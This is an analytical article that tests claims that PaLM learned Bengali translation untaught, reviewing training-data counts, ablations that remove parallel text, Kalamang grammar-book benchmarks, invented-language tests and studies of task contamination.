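Much of the improvement came from getting PaLM to write in Bengali. With the usual prompt, a third of the output was not in Bengali. If those sentences had scored zero and the rest had been as good as the output prompted with the language's Bengali name, the score would have been about 29, close to the actual 27.8. PaLM could already write Bengali, since a single word can't have taught it the language. The name only specified which language to use. This fits Mitchell's account of prompting very well.

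The results for translation into English confirm this. PaLM almost always wrote English when the prompt asked for it, and the Bengali name did not help. Five examples raised the score by 4.6 BLEU, so examples can improve a translation in ways other than getting PaLM to write in the right language. But five sentence pairs are far too few to teach the vocabulary and grammar needed to translate 1,012 sentences.

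PaLM's translation ability also did not depend on the exact prompt having appeared in its training data. The researchers found "Bengali:" in front of a translation only twice in that data, compared with 415 times for "French:". They list no cases of the language's Bengali name in that position, yet prompting with that name worked much better than prompting with "Bengali:". Their search covered only frequent labels that ended in a colon, so it could have missed some cases.

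The scores show that PaLM could translate encyclopedia sentences in both directions. The test didn't include dialects, poetry, informal messages or Bengali typed in Latin letters, so the scores don't establish that PaLM could translate "all of Bengali".

### Which claims were true

The narrator's claim was false if "not trained to know" meant that PaLM had trained on no Bengali text, since Google's own paper listed about 194 million Bengali tokens. The claim is also hard to defend if it meant that nobody had intended to include Bengali, because Google chose web pages, conversations and Wikipedia articles in many languages, and Post named Bengali as one of the languages in training. CBS News might have meant that PaLM had no Bengali lessons of the kind a person would get, but viewers could not have known that, and no language model has such lessons in English either.

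Pichai's claim that PaLM had never seen parallel Bengali and English sentences was also false. Even by the lowest estimate above, the training data contained thousands of such pairs. Pichai spoke a year before these counts came out and may have meant only that Google had not added a collection of translations. But his claim covered all of the training data, and checking it would have required searching the corpus.

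Pichai's other claim, that nobody had explicitly taught PaLM to translate or answer questions, is probably true. Briakou and colleagues also describe the translations in the corpus as unintentional. The evidence comes from people with access to Google's data, and outsiders can't check it. Post's statement that Google did not train PaLM to translate is true in the same limited sense. The added claim that PaLM learned "on its own" is true in the sense that it had no deliberate instruction, but its training data did contain examples.

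Nobody has done the search needed to settle whether PaLM's training corpus contained examples of question answering in Bengali. Half of the corpus was social media conversations, in which people often ask and answer questions, so it would be surprising if the Bengali text included no examples. The pizza question was a better test of transfer from English, because PaLM probably had little or no Bengali text about pizza. But it was a single question chosen for a demonstration, and nobody has published a search for Bengali pages on the subject.

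Mitchell was right that PaLM had trained on Bengali, and Bender was right that Manyika's "all of Bengali" went beyond any published test. Mitchell's more general claim, that no model can use a language it has had no access to, may also be right, but PaLM isn't evidence for it because PaLM did have access to Bengali. The counts alone can't show how much of PaLM's skill came from the translations. Briakou and colleagues investigated that question by training smaller models without the translations.

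## Training runs with mixed-language text removed

Measuring how much translations in the training data mattered requires retraining the model without them, because a count shows only what the model could have learned from. Retraining PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), would have been extremely expensive, so Briakou and colleagues trained models of nearly the same design, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of PaLM's data. The results are fairly clear for French but almost useless for Bengali.

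### Smaller versions of PaLM

Researchers sorted PaLM's natural-language data into four groups: English, the 44 other languages, bilingual text without translations, and text with at least one translation pair. They sampled a corpus of 51.2 million blocks of 2,048 tokens, or about 105 billion tokens, keeping the groups in their original proportions. Then they made three more corpora of the same size by removing one group at a time and replacing it with text from another group.

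| Corpus | English | Other languages | Bilingual, no translations | With translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 84.3% | 14.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| No translations | 84.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | – |
| No bilingual text | 84.3% | 15.7% | – | – |
| English only | 100% | – | – | – |

The removals are cumulative, so the corpus without bilingual text has no translations either. The corpus without translations has about 50% more of the other bilingual text, which replaced the removed translations.

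The next table averages the scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian, the four languages with the most text. "No examples" and "five examples" refer to the number of worked translations in the prompt.

| Model and test | Full sample | No translations | No bilingual text | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, into English, no examples (BLEU) | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion, into English, no examples (BLEU) | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |
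| 1 billion, into English, five examples (BLEU) | 14.8 | 8.9 | – | – |
| 8 billion, into English, five examples (BLEU) | 30.4 | 27.4 | – | – |
| 1 billion, from English, five examples (chrF) | 30.9 | 18.7 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
| 8 billion, from English, five examples (chrF) | 47.7 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 |

The dashes replace figures that can't be right. For translation into English with five examples, the paper gives identical scores for the last two corpora in all 44 languages at both model sizes. Separately trained models would not get the same scores to a decimal place 88 times, so somebody probably copied one column over the other.

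Replacing the translations with other bilingual text lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 BLEU, more than half of the original score, although only 0.5% of the corpus contained translations. Removing the rest of the bilingual text lowered it by only another 1.2. Without the translations, the larger model's score fell by 1.8 BLEU, or by 3.0 when the prompt contained examples.

For translation from English, the larger model lost 3.0 chrF without the translations and another 4.0 without the other bilingual text. Briakou and colleagues suggest that a larger model, given examples to follow, can make better use of weak evidence about how two languages correspond. The extra bilingual text in the second corpus may also have reduced the effect of removing the translations.

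The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on English text still scored 17.3 BLEU when translating into English. The paper describes this ability as limited to languages in Latin script, which is nearly right. The model scored 23.1 for French and 24.6 for Portuguese, but only 1.5 for Vietnamese, which also uses Latin script. It scored 7.4 for Russian and 3.5 for Chinese, and no more than 1.5 for any other language in a non-Latin script.

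French and Portuguese share thousands of words with English, so a model can guess much of a French sentence from its English cognates. Cognates help much less with Russian, and the model's Russian score suggests that some Russian text remained after filtering. If this corpus contained other languages at the rate Blevins and Zettlemoyer found in C4, the "English only" model trained on well over 200 million tokens of them. Its French score therefore doesn't show that a model can translate French without training on any.

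Scores for single languages also vary for no obvious reason. With no examples in the prompt, the larger model's Portuguese score rose from 24.3 to 29.6 when the researchers removed all bilingual text. Averages over four languages are steadier, but a loss of 1.8 BLEU is small compared with that 5.3-point rise. The smaller model's loss of 7.4 BLEU is much more reliable, since all four languages fell by between 5 and 9 points.

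### Bengali in the smaller models

| Model and test | Full sample | No translations | No bilingual text | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, into English, no examples (BLEU) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion, into English, no examples (BLEU) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 billion, into English, five examples (BLEU) | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 8 billion, into English, five examples (BLEU) | 5.8 | 2.8 | – | – |
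| 1 billion, from English, five examples (chrF) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion, from English, five examples (chrF) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Neither model could translate Bengali, even when trained on the full sample. PaLM itself, given five examples, scored 35.4 BLEU into English and 47.2 chrF into Bengali. Most of the differences in this table are between scores that all reflect failed translation, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score into Bengali rose as the researchers removed relevant text.

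Only one Bengali score was high enough to fall much. Given five examples, the larger model scored 5.8 when translating Bengali into English, and 2.8 when trained without the translations. That drop fits the French results, but a system scoring 5.8 gets little more than scattered words and names right.

The smaller models were trained on 105 billion tokens, about 13% of PaLM's 780 billion, so they had far less Bengali to learn from. If their training text was an even sample of PaLM's, it contained about 26 million Bengali tokens and between 2,500 and 6,000 Bengali–English sentence pairs, depending on how much text the original search covered. The models may have been too small, the text too scarce, or both, so the experiment can't show how much PaLM's Bengali translation depended on the pairs in its corpus.

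### Twelve models trained on web text

Shao and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment on the English, German, Spanish and French web text that they had searched for bilingual documents. They trained 12 models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, each on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of one other language. Each of the three language pairs had four models: one trained on all the text, one on the text without bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents restored, and one with only the code-switched documents restored. Every translation prompt included five examples.

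Bilingual documents made up 2.8% of the English–German corpus, 2.4% of the English–French one and 1.6% of the English–Spanish one. The parallel documents were only about 0.3% of each.

| Direction (BLEU) | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switched restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
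| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

The paper gives the four averages as 22.3, 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4. The first matches the rows above, but the other three should be 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. The corrections don't change the main result. Removing about 2% of the corpus cut translation scores by more than half, and putting back the parallel documents recovered most of the loss.

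This is strong evidence that the parallel documents themselves mattered, because the corpora with and without them differ by so little text. Sixty billion tokens of ordinary French did not make up for the loss of perhaps 400 million tokens of parallel text.

Shao and colleagues conclude that code-switching contributes very little, but its effect varied by language. In German it made no real difference. In Spanish it raised the score for translation into English from 8.3 to 16.0, recovering more than half of what the model had lost, and in French it raised the score for translation from English by 5.3 points. Some of the articles with foreign phrases that they counted as code-switching may also explain those phrases in the other language. Chance could also account for part of the difference between languages, since the researchers trained only one model for each combination.

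### Why translation suffers more than comprehension

Part of the loss came from models failing to switch languages. Shao and colleagues checked 1,000 attempts to translate English into German. The model trained on all the text wrote German 87% of the time, while the one trained without bilingual documents did so only 44% of the time. Most of the other outputs were in English. This makes sense for a model trained almost entirely on single-language documents, where English text is followed by more English. The problem persisted even with five examples in the prompt.

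The outputs that were in German also got worse, falling from 17.4 to 7.7 BLEU. The researchers read 100 of these and found that they usually preserved who did what but lost the details. The model left out "immediately" when translating "The students should receive a grant immediately", and in another sentence it turned "his kids and his wife" into "his family and his wife".

The models' internal representations suggest why. The researchers gave each model 3,000 sentences and their translations, and recorded the list of numbers that represents each sentence at a given layer, or stage of processing. They checked how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its own translation, and did the same with 2,000 pairs of single words.

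| Layer | Sentences, all text | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all text | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Matching whole sentences remained easy, but matching words became much harder. A sentence about a German court ruling can be matched to its translation because both mention a court, a date and the same people. To translate it, the model has to choose the right word for "appeal" rather than a related word like "complaint". Parallel text gives direct evidence for that choice, because the right word appears next to or shortly after the original. Text in separate languages gives only indirect evidence, because the two words appear in similar contexts.

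Even so, the model without bilingual documents matched 55% of the words at layer 12, far more than it would by guessing. This suggests that models can learn a good part of a bilingual dictionary from text that mostly keeps the languages separate.

The question-answering tests fit this explanation. In one test, the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in the other, so the model had to translate the answer. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5% without bilingual documents and rose to 31.7% with the parallel ones restored. In the other test, only the question was in a different language, so the model could copy the answer from the passage. Without bilingual documents, that score rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.2%. Both tests' scores are averages over German and Spanish only.

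Shao and colleagues report that understanding and reasoning hardly changed on the remaining tests, but these tests are weaker evidence than they look. Most have the question and the answers in the same language, and a model trained on 60 billion tokens of Spanish can answer a Spanish question without help from English. Several scores were also close to chance from the start, so they can't show whether removing text did any harm. On a German test with two possible answers, for example, the model got 51.9% right with all the text and 52.0% without the bilingual documents.

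The better evidence comes from tests on which the models scored above chance. On XNLI, where guessing gets 33%, the German score fell from 44.5% to 43.4%, the Spanish from 43.5% to 42.3% and the French from 44.6% to 44.0%. These small losses support the claim that comprehension mostly survives the removal of mixed-language text, at least for languages with plenty of text of their own.

### Adding translations instead of removing them

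In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added translated text instead of removing it. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on up to 167 billion tokens of mostly English web text and added collections of translated sentences in Indonesian and Chinese. The translations came to about 4.5 billion tokens, or 2.7% of the training text, a much larger share than parallel documents had in the web corpora above. They removed an equal amount of ordinary text to keep the total about the same for every model.

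The table shows BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Indonesian and Chinese sentences only | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Both halves of each pair, kept apart | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Pairs side by side, spread through training | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
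| Pairs side by side, at the end of training | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

The model with nothing added could not translate, although its web text was 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese. If those are shares of tokens, it trained on roughly 320 million tokens of Indonesian and 200 million of Chinese. The Chinese total is about the size of PaLM's Bengali text. So a few hundred million tokens of a language don't guarantee that a small model can translate it.

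Comparing the two middle rows gives a rough estimate of how much a translation on a separate page helps. In the first, the training data included the Indonesian sentences but not their English translations. In the second, it included both, but the team shuffled the English so that an unrelated sentence followed each Indonesian one. Adding the English translations raised the Indonesian-to-English score from 9.8 to 13.9 with examples in the prompt, and from 5.9 to 14.7 without them. For Chinese to English, it lowered the score with examples and raised it slightly without them.

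That only weakly supports the idea that separated translations help. The shuffling also created a lot of text that switches between Indonesian and English, which may have taught the model to change languages. It also removed sentences from their surrounding pages, and that context might have helped the model connect the two versions.

Placing sentences next to their translations made far more difference than including both versions separately in the corpus. The resulting model beat a BLOOM model of the same size in all four translation directions. BLOOM had trained on 20 gigabytes of Indonesian and 261 gigabytes of Chinese, while the text added for this model included less than 5 gigabytes of each.

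The order of the two sentences in each pair also mattered. A model that finished its training on English sentences followed by their Indonesian translations scored 44.2 BLEU from English to Indonesian with no examples, but 0.07 in the other direction. Web pages presumably contain pairs in both orders, so models trained on them would have a smaller gap between directions, but a count of pairs doesn't show how many are in each order. A model that saw all the translations at the beginning of training later lost its ability to translate between English and Chinese completely.

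In this study, translations also affected comprehension. On two Indonesian tests with two possible answers per question, models that finished training on Chinese–English pairs averaged 50%, the same as guessing. Models that finished on Indonesian–English pairs averaged 55% to 56%. This is most likely because the translated sentences supplied much of the Indonesian text. Removing translations could therefore damage comprehension of a language with little text of its own, an effect that Shao and colleagues could not have found with French or German.

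Qorib and colleagues also looked at translation word by word, using a model trained without added translations. They built a small dictionary from the test sentences and searched the training text for each Indonesian or Chinese word. A word had a "bilingual signal" if it appeared at least once with its English translation in the same stretch of 2,048 tokens. They then grouped words by frequency and checked how often the correct English word appeared in the model's translation.

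Among words of similar frequency, the model correctly translated those with a bilingual signal more often than those without. This comparison partly separates the effect of a word's frequency from the effect of appearing near its translation. But a name such as "Jakarta" is spelled the same in Indonesian and English, so it counts as having a bilingual signal even though the model can just copy it. The same pattern appeared in Chinese, which has far fewer such cases. Still, words that web writers choose to translate or explain may be easier to learn for other reasons, so the pattern doesn't prove that the bilingual passages caused the better translations.

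### Deliberate code-switching

Web pages with foreign quotations are a poor test of how mixing languages can affect a model. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) made their own code-switched text. They had a large language model rewrite two-thirds of a 100-million-word corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. In half of the rewritten documents, it replaced individual words, as in an English sentence with the Dutch "brood" in place of "bread". In the rest, it translated about half of the sentences. The original and its translation never appeared side by side.

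The models were tiny, with about 98 million parameters, but the team trained eight copies under each condition, so chance is less of a concern than in the other studies. The team tested whether each of 997 sentences was closest to its own translation. For English and Chinese, this was true 61.4% of the time in models trained on the rewritten text in stages, from mixed words to mixed sentences to single-language documents. It was true only 5.5% of the time in models trained on the original documents in the same order.

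English and Dutch were easier to match even without code-switching, probably because they share an alphabet and many words. Shao and colleagues' models matched sentences almost perfectly without bilingual documents, but only between European languages and after training on more than a thousand times as much text. A model might need bilingual text more for English and Bengali, which have different scripts, than for English and French.

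Two results suggest that the models learned something general. Words that the rewriting had never switched into another language also moved closer to their translations, though by less than the switched words did. When the team replaced words with random foreign ones, sentence matching did not improve, so the replacements had to make sense in context. Banglish posts may help models in a similar way, though they would mostly connect English with Bengali written in Latin letters.

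Greater internal similarity between languages did little for performance. The average score on a broad set of language tests rose from 46.36 to 46.72 when the team introduced the code-switched text in stages, and by a statistically insignificant amount when they shuffled it. Rooryck and colleagues give no translation scores, so their results don't contradict the finding that ordinary web code-switching did little for German translation. Their results show that internal similarity between languages is a poor measure of what a model can do. The same caution applies to the sentence matching that Shao and colleagues use to explain why comprehension survived.

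### Transfer between languages learned separately

Among the main ablations, only the "English only" models were trained without ordinary text in the second language. The models without bilingual documents still trained on billions of tokens of German or French. Their results show how a model learns two languages from separate documents, which is very different from learning a language it has never trained on.

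Earlier work had shown that separate learning can be enough for some tasks. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2020), Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama trained a model on English, froze everything except its word representations, and trained new ones on text in another language. After the model had learned a task from English examples, it could do the task in the other language about as well as a model trained on many languages together. The frozen part had evidently learned things about English that were useful in the other language. Zhou and colleagues' finding that a single rotation can match separately trained models is consistent with this.

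These results make cross-lingual transfer a realistic explanation for comprehension and classification in a second language. The model still needs some text in that language, because it can't learn which concept an unfamiliar Bengali word stands for unless the word appears in some context.

### Whether larger models still need translations

The evidence that translations matter less in larger models comes from the two sizes of PaLM model that Briakou and colleagues trained. With five examples in the prompt, the loss for the four largest languages fell from 5.9 BLEU (40% of the score) at 1 billion parameters to 3.0 BLEU (10%) at 8 billion. Shao and colleagues' 1.35-billion-parameter models lost about half of their score when translating into English, roughly in line with the smaller PaLM model. Shao and colleagues did not train larger models, so their results are not evidence for or against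 an effect of size.

PaLM is about 67 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model, or slightly more than two further eightfold increases. Two model sizes are far too few to establish a reliable trend, but if each increase halved the drop in BLEU again, removing the translations from PaLM's corpus would have lowered its French score by less than 1 BLEU. The team also trained both models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the larger one, and the effect of more training is unknown.

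For languages with less text, removing the mixed-language text reduced translation quality more in the larger model than in the smaller one. The average loss across 29 of these languages, with five examples, was 0.3 BLEU in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger. The smaller model could barely translate these languages, so its scores had little room to fall. Bengali showed no loss in the smaller model and a loss of 3.0 BLEU in the larger. The loss might shrink again in a model that translates Bengali well, but neither model came close to doing so.

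It is also unclear why the French loss shrank. Larger models may be better at connecting languages they have learned from separate text, and so need translations less. Or they may be better at using the few translations that the filters missed. Both teams' filters could miss very short translations, such as a French word with its English meaning in brackets or a single translated proverb on a 1,000-word page.

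Claims about untaught skills depend heavily on whether models translate through transfer or by learning from translations the filter missed. Training models of several sizes on the same single-language text, with known numbers of translation pairs added, could help to distinguish these explanations. If large models translated well with no added pairs and barely improved as the number rose, transfer would be the better explanation. If their scores rose sharply after the first few thousand pairs, even a very good filter might leave enough translations behind to explain the skill.

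## Tests on languages and tasks that the data barely contain

Researchers can avoid removing a language from a corpus by choosing one with so little text online that there is hardly anything to remove. If a model can still translate it, the knowledge must have come from the prompt, related languages, or text that nobody had counted.

### One language, one grammar book

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. The linguist Eline Visser published an online dictionary of it in 2020 and a 500-page grammar in 2022. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models materials like these in the prompt and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test, lists the materials as the grammar, a word list with English meanings and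 375 translated sentence pairs. It says Kalamang has "virtually no web presence".

With the materials, the models' best scores were 44.7 chrF for translation into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Without them, models scored near zero, according to *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026). A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 into English and 57.0 into Kalamang.

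*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out several weaknesses in the human comparison. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and the person taking it could learn from them during the test. When Google later repeated the comparison, the human test-taker, who was not fluent in Kalamang, also graded the translations. The human lead of 7 to 11 points is therefore only a rough guide.

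### What the grammar contributed

Aycock and colleagues studied which part of the book helped by separating its examples (Kalamang words and sentences with translations) from its grammar explanations. They gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and tested it on all 100 sentences. The scores are in chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs.

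| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentence pairs, the word list and 400 other pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, the word list and the 400 other pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

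The scores in the top row don't mean that Gemini knew some Kalamang. Chance overlaps between letters earn a few points, and a program that only looked up each word in the dictionary scored 18.9 and 18.2.

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but on their own they were as useful as the whole book for translation into English. The explanations were less useful than a word list one-ninth as long. Aycock and colleagues could predict a prompt's score from how many of the test's words it contained, and they conclude that the explanations added nothing significant beyond extra vocabulary. Their conclusion is convincing for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored about three points higher than the examples alone, whether or not the prompt also included the word list and the 400 other pairs, and 100 sentences are too few to rule out a small benefit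 from the explanations.

The team also trained NLLB, a small translation model, on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, and 28.6 into English, about six points lower. NLLB could already translate many other languages, so a model without that ability would probably need more than 1,200 pairs.

Later work on grammar supports this. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites similar findings from other teams, including one that got worse translations when it asked models to reason step by step about the rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested grammar-based translation on made-up formal languages, giving models the full grammar in the prompt. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences got longer. The most common errors were choosing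 the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving one untranslated.

Training can make models better at using such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training favours those that score better, here on chrF. With these materials in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's score for translation into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6, even though Kalamang was left out of the training. The model's average over five languages left out of the training rose from 18 to 27. Ordinary training on correct translations lowered that average to 9, although it worked better than reinforcement learning for the languages in the training set.

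"Unseen" in that title refers only to this last stage of training. One of the five languages was Guarani, which Aycock and colleagues treat as already seen by models. Gemini scored 41.3 translating Guarani into English with no materials, and adding a grammar book lowered the score to 38.7.

Even Kalamang may not stay absent from training data for long. Its grammar is available from the publisher as a free PDF, along with the source files, so a corpus built from PDFs could easily include the grammar. The evidence that Kalamang was absent came mainly from its small web presence and models' low scores when tested without reference materials. Newer models need their own test without these materials. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* cites near-zero scores in November 2026, but they come from Tanzer and colleagues' original test.

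### Separating the prompt from earlier knowledge

A test with no reference materials in the prompt shows what a model learned about a language in training, but not how much it relies on that learning once it has a dictionary. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tests this with a cipher on Manchu, which has few speakers left but a large historical literature. The researchers changed the characters of every Manchu word in the prompt, including those in the dictionary entries and example sentences, and left the English unchanged. A model could still match each word to its dictionary entry, but could no longer use what it had learned about the word in training.

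All the models did somewhat worse with the cipher, so they had presumably learned some Manchu in training. Except for DeepSeek-V3, the drop was fairly small, which suggests that the other models relied mainly on the prompt. The drop may overstate how much Manchu the models had learned, because a cipher also disguises names and produces letter sequences that tokenizers handle badly.

Internet access can confuse the two sources just as easily. The International Linguistics Olympiad asks contestants to work out the rules of a little-known language from a few examples. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, the blogger yongzx gave the 2025 puzzles to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from that year. With internet access, it did very well, partly because it found the official solutions and other material on the languages. Without internet access, it answered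 8 of 98 questions correctly.

Without reference materials, models' results on rare languages vary widely. *Ibom NLP* (2025) reports extremely low scores for GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two Gemini models on languages of Akwa Ibom, a state in southern Nigeria, although Google says Gemini supports more than 400 languages. Translation into these languages was especially poor. GPT-2 likewise translated into French worse than from it, and *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) also attributes this pattern to how well models know the language they are writing. A good command of English may inflate scores on grammar-book tests too. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes an extension of the Kalamang method to 16 languages and calls the translations into English from Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang, which scored 25 to 55 chrF++, "almost usable".

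*ELR-1000* (2025) found a similar range among endangered and Indigenous languages of India. Most models translated Khortha and Sadri noticeably better than Santali, Mundari, Ho, Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, on which they failed almost completely. The models' output was often fluent but invented. The paper suggests that pretraining had given the models some knowledge of certain languages. Transfer from Hindi is another likely reason, because Khortha and Sadri are related to it and the other five are not. Scores alone can't separate the two explanations, but knowing how much of each language was in the training data would help.

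### Languages that somebody invented

The surest way to guarantee that a model has not trained on a language is to invent a new one. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Camlang, an invented language that combines natural-looking features in a way that no known language does. The guarantee ends once the language appears online, where older invented languages such as Klingon have been for decades.

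*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 21 of these older languages. Some, like Interlingua, borrow their vocabulary from natural languages, so an English speaker can guess much of "Tote le esseres human nasce libere". Others, like Klingon and the Elvish language Quenya, use words their creators made up. The table shows how far the models' average chrF++ scores exceeded the score for copying the original sentence.

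| Models | Vocabulary | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | Borrowed | 5.9 | 20.1 |
| Ten open models | Made up | −1.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Borrowed | 22.6 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Made up | 15.6 | 31.1 |

The open models could often understand borrowed words but did barely better than copying when the words were made up, as one would expect if they relied mostly on transfer from English, Spanish and other languages. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translated the made-up vocabularies into English almost as well as the borrowed ones. Both also matched the reference translation of "A woman is reading" into Klingon exactly, which none of the ten open models did.

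Transfer can't explain that, because the meaning of a made-up word can't be inferred from other languages. The two models must have trained on Klingon text, dictionaries or lessons. Many of the test sentences come from public collections, so the models may have memorised some of the translations.

Jeong and colleagues measured exposure directly for OLMo 2, an open model with a searchable corpus. They took up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from each language's text and counted how often each appeared in the corpus. Among the languages with borrowed words, those whose sequences appeared more often were translated better, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two translation directions. The languages with made-up vocabularies showed no clear relationship, but only five of the 21 languages are of this kind, too few to show much. Searching for exact eight-token matches also misses short phrases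 and dictionary entries.

Adding the closest dictionary entries to the prompt helped more when a language's words were made up than when they were borrowed. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for translation into English by 9.8 points for languages with made-up words and 5.1 points for those with borrowed words.

The team also trained Qwen3.5-9B on translated sentences to see how much text it needed. Its English-to-Quenya score was 8.6 before training and only 11.3 after 16,384 tokens, but it reached 50.7 after 262,144 tokens and 68.3 after about a million. A million tokens would be roughly 0.0001% of PaLM's training data. The same text scattered through a huge corpus would probably teach a model much less, because this training used only translations and the test sentences came from the same collections. But an amount of parallel text too small to appear in most tables of language shares could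 still matter a great deal.

### Training examples of a task

A model may also have trained on examples of a task that its developers did not intend to teach it. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) looked for such examples in 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna. Most of the tasks involved choosing a label, such as whether a film review is positive. The study counted any example that included both a question and its answer, even if it did not come from the test itself.

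Li and Flanigan searched for examples of each task in training data that was small enough to inspect. They also asked models to write examples of each task and, for a task with open-ended answers, checked whether the output exactly matched the published data. All three methods can miss a lot, because examples may be in an unexpected format and a model may not reproduce what it trained on. They also compared performance on tasks released before and after a model's training data was collected. This should miss fewer cases, but newer tasks might be harder. To check for that, they tested models trained specifically on each task, which did about as well on the new tasks as on the old ones.

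The 12 models were much more likely to beat a simple baseline, always giving the most common answer, on tasks older than their training data than on newer ones. Li and Flanigan excluded five of the 56 pairings of a model with a newer task as possibly contaminated, because the model could write examples of the task. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of the other 51.

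That result is less damning than it looks. Going by the dates in the paper, 28 of the 51 combinations involve four early models whose training data ended in 2020 or earlier. The five combinations that Li and Flanigan set aside all involve later GPT-3 models, which were among the strongest in the study. A capable model can also make up an example from a description of the task, so producing one is weak evidence that the model was trained on such examples.

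The searches also gave mixed evidence. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA, an open model, with extra training on instructions. Its extra data contained eight examples of the film-review task, and it scored 14.6 percentage points higher than LLaMA on that task. But it also gained 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples. Learning to follow instructions in general could explain both gains.

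A stronger result comes from Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries. Models that exactly reproduced more of its published queries, without seeing the table names in the prompt, also did better on the test, with a correlation of about 0.9. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement the examples caused. They also suspect that test data may have entered training through users' prompts, which a web search wouldn't reveal. Researchers had tried one new test on GPT-3 before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used their prompts to update its models.

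It is therefore hard to test a claim like Google's that nobody trained PaLM to translate or answer questions, because a search that finds no examples may have missed them. Comparing dates doesn't help for these tasks either, because people published translations and quizzes long before language models existed. To show that a model can do a task without examples in its training data, researchers need a new task or complete control over that data.

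### Building new skills from known parts

Models can do new things with familiar parts, and the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control all the training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch only on chains of simple steps, each of which replaced one letter with a string of letters or a string of letters with one letter. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a".

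The team then gave the model long strings to reduce to a single letter. It could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve most of the test problems using only the steps it had learned. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for ending with the right letter in the right format, without showing it any solutions. Before this stage, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of the same difficulty within 16 attempts.

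It did this by using shortcuts that were not in the original training data. Instead of turning "bae" into "bc" and then into "a", it learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. It also learned to make separate replacements at the same time. The researchers knew every rule, so they could confirm that each shortcut was valid.

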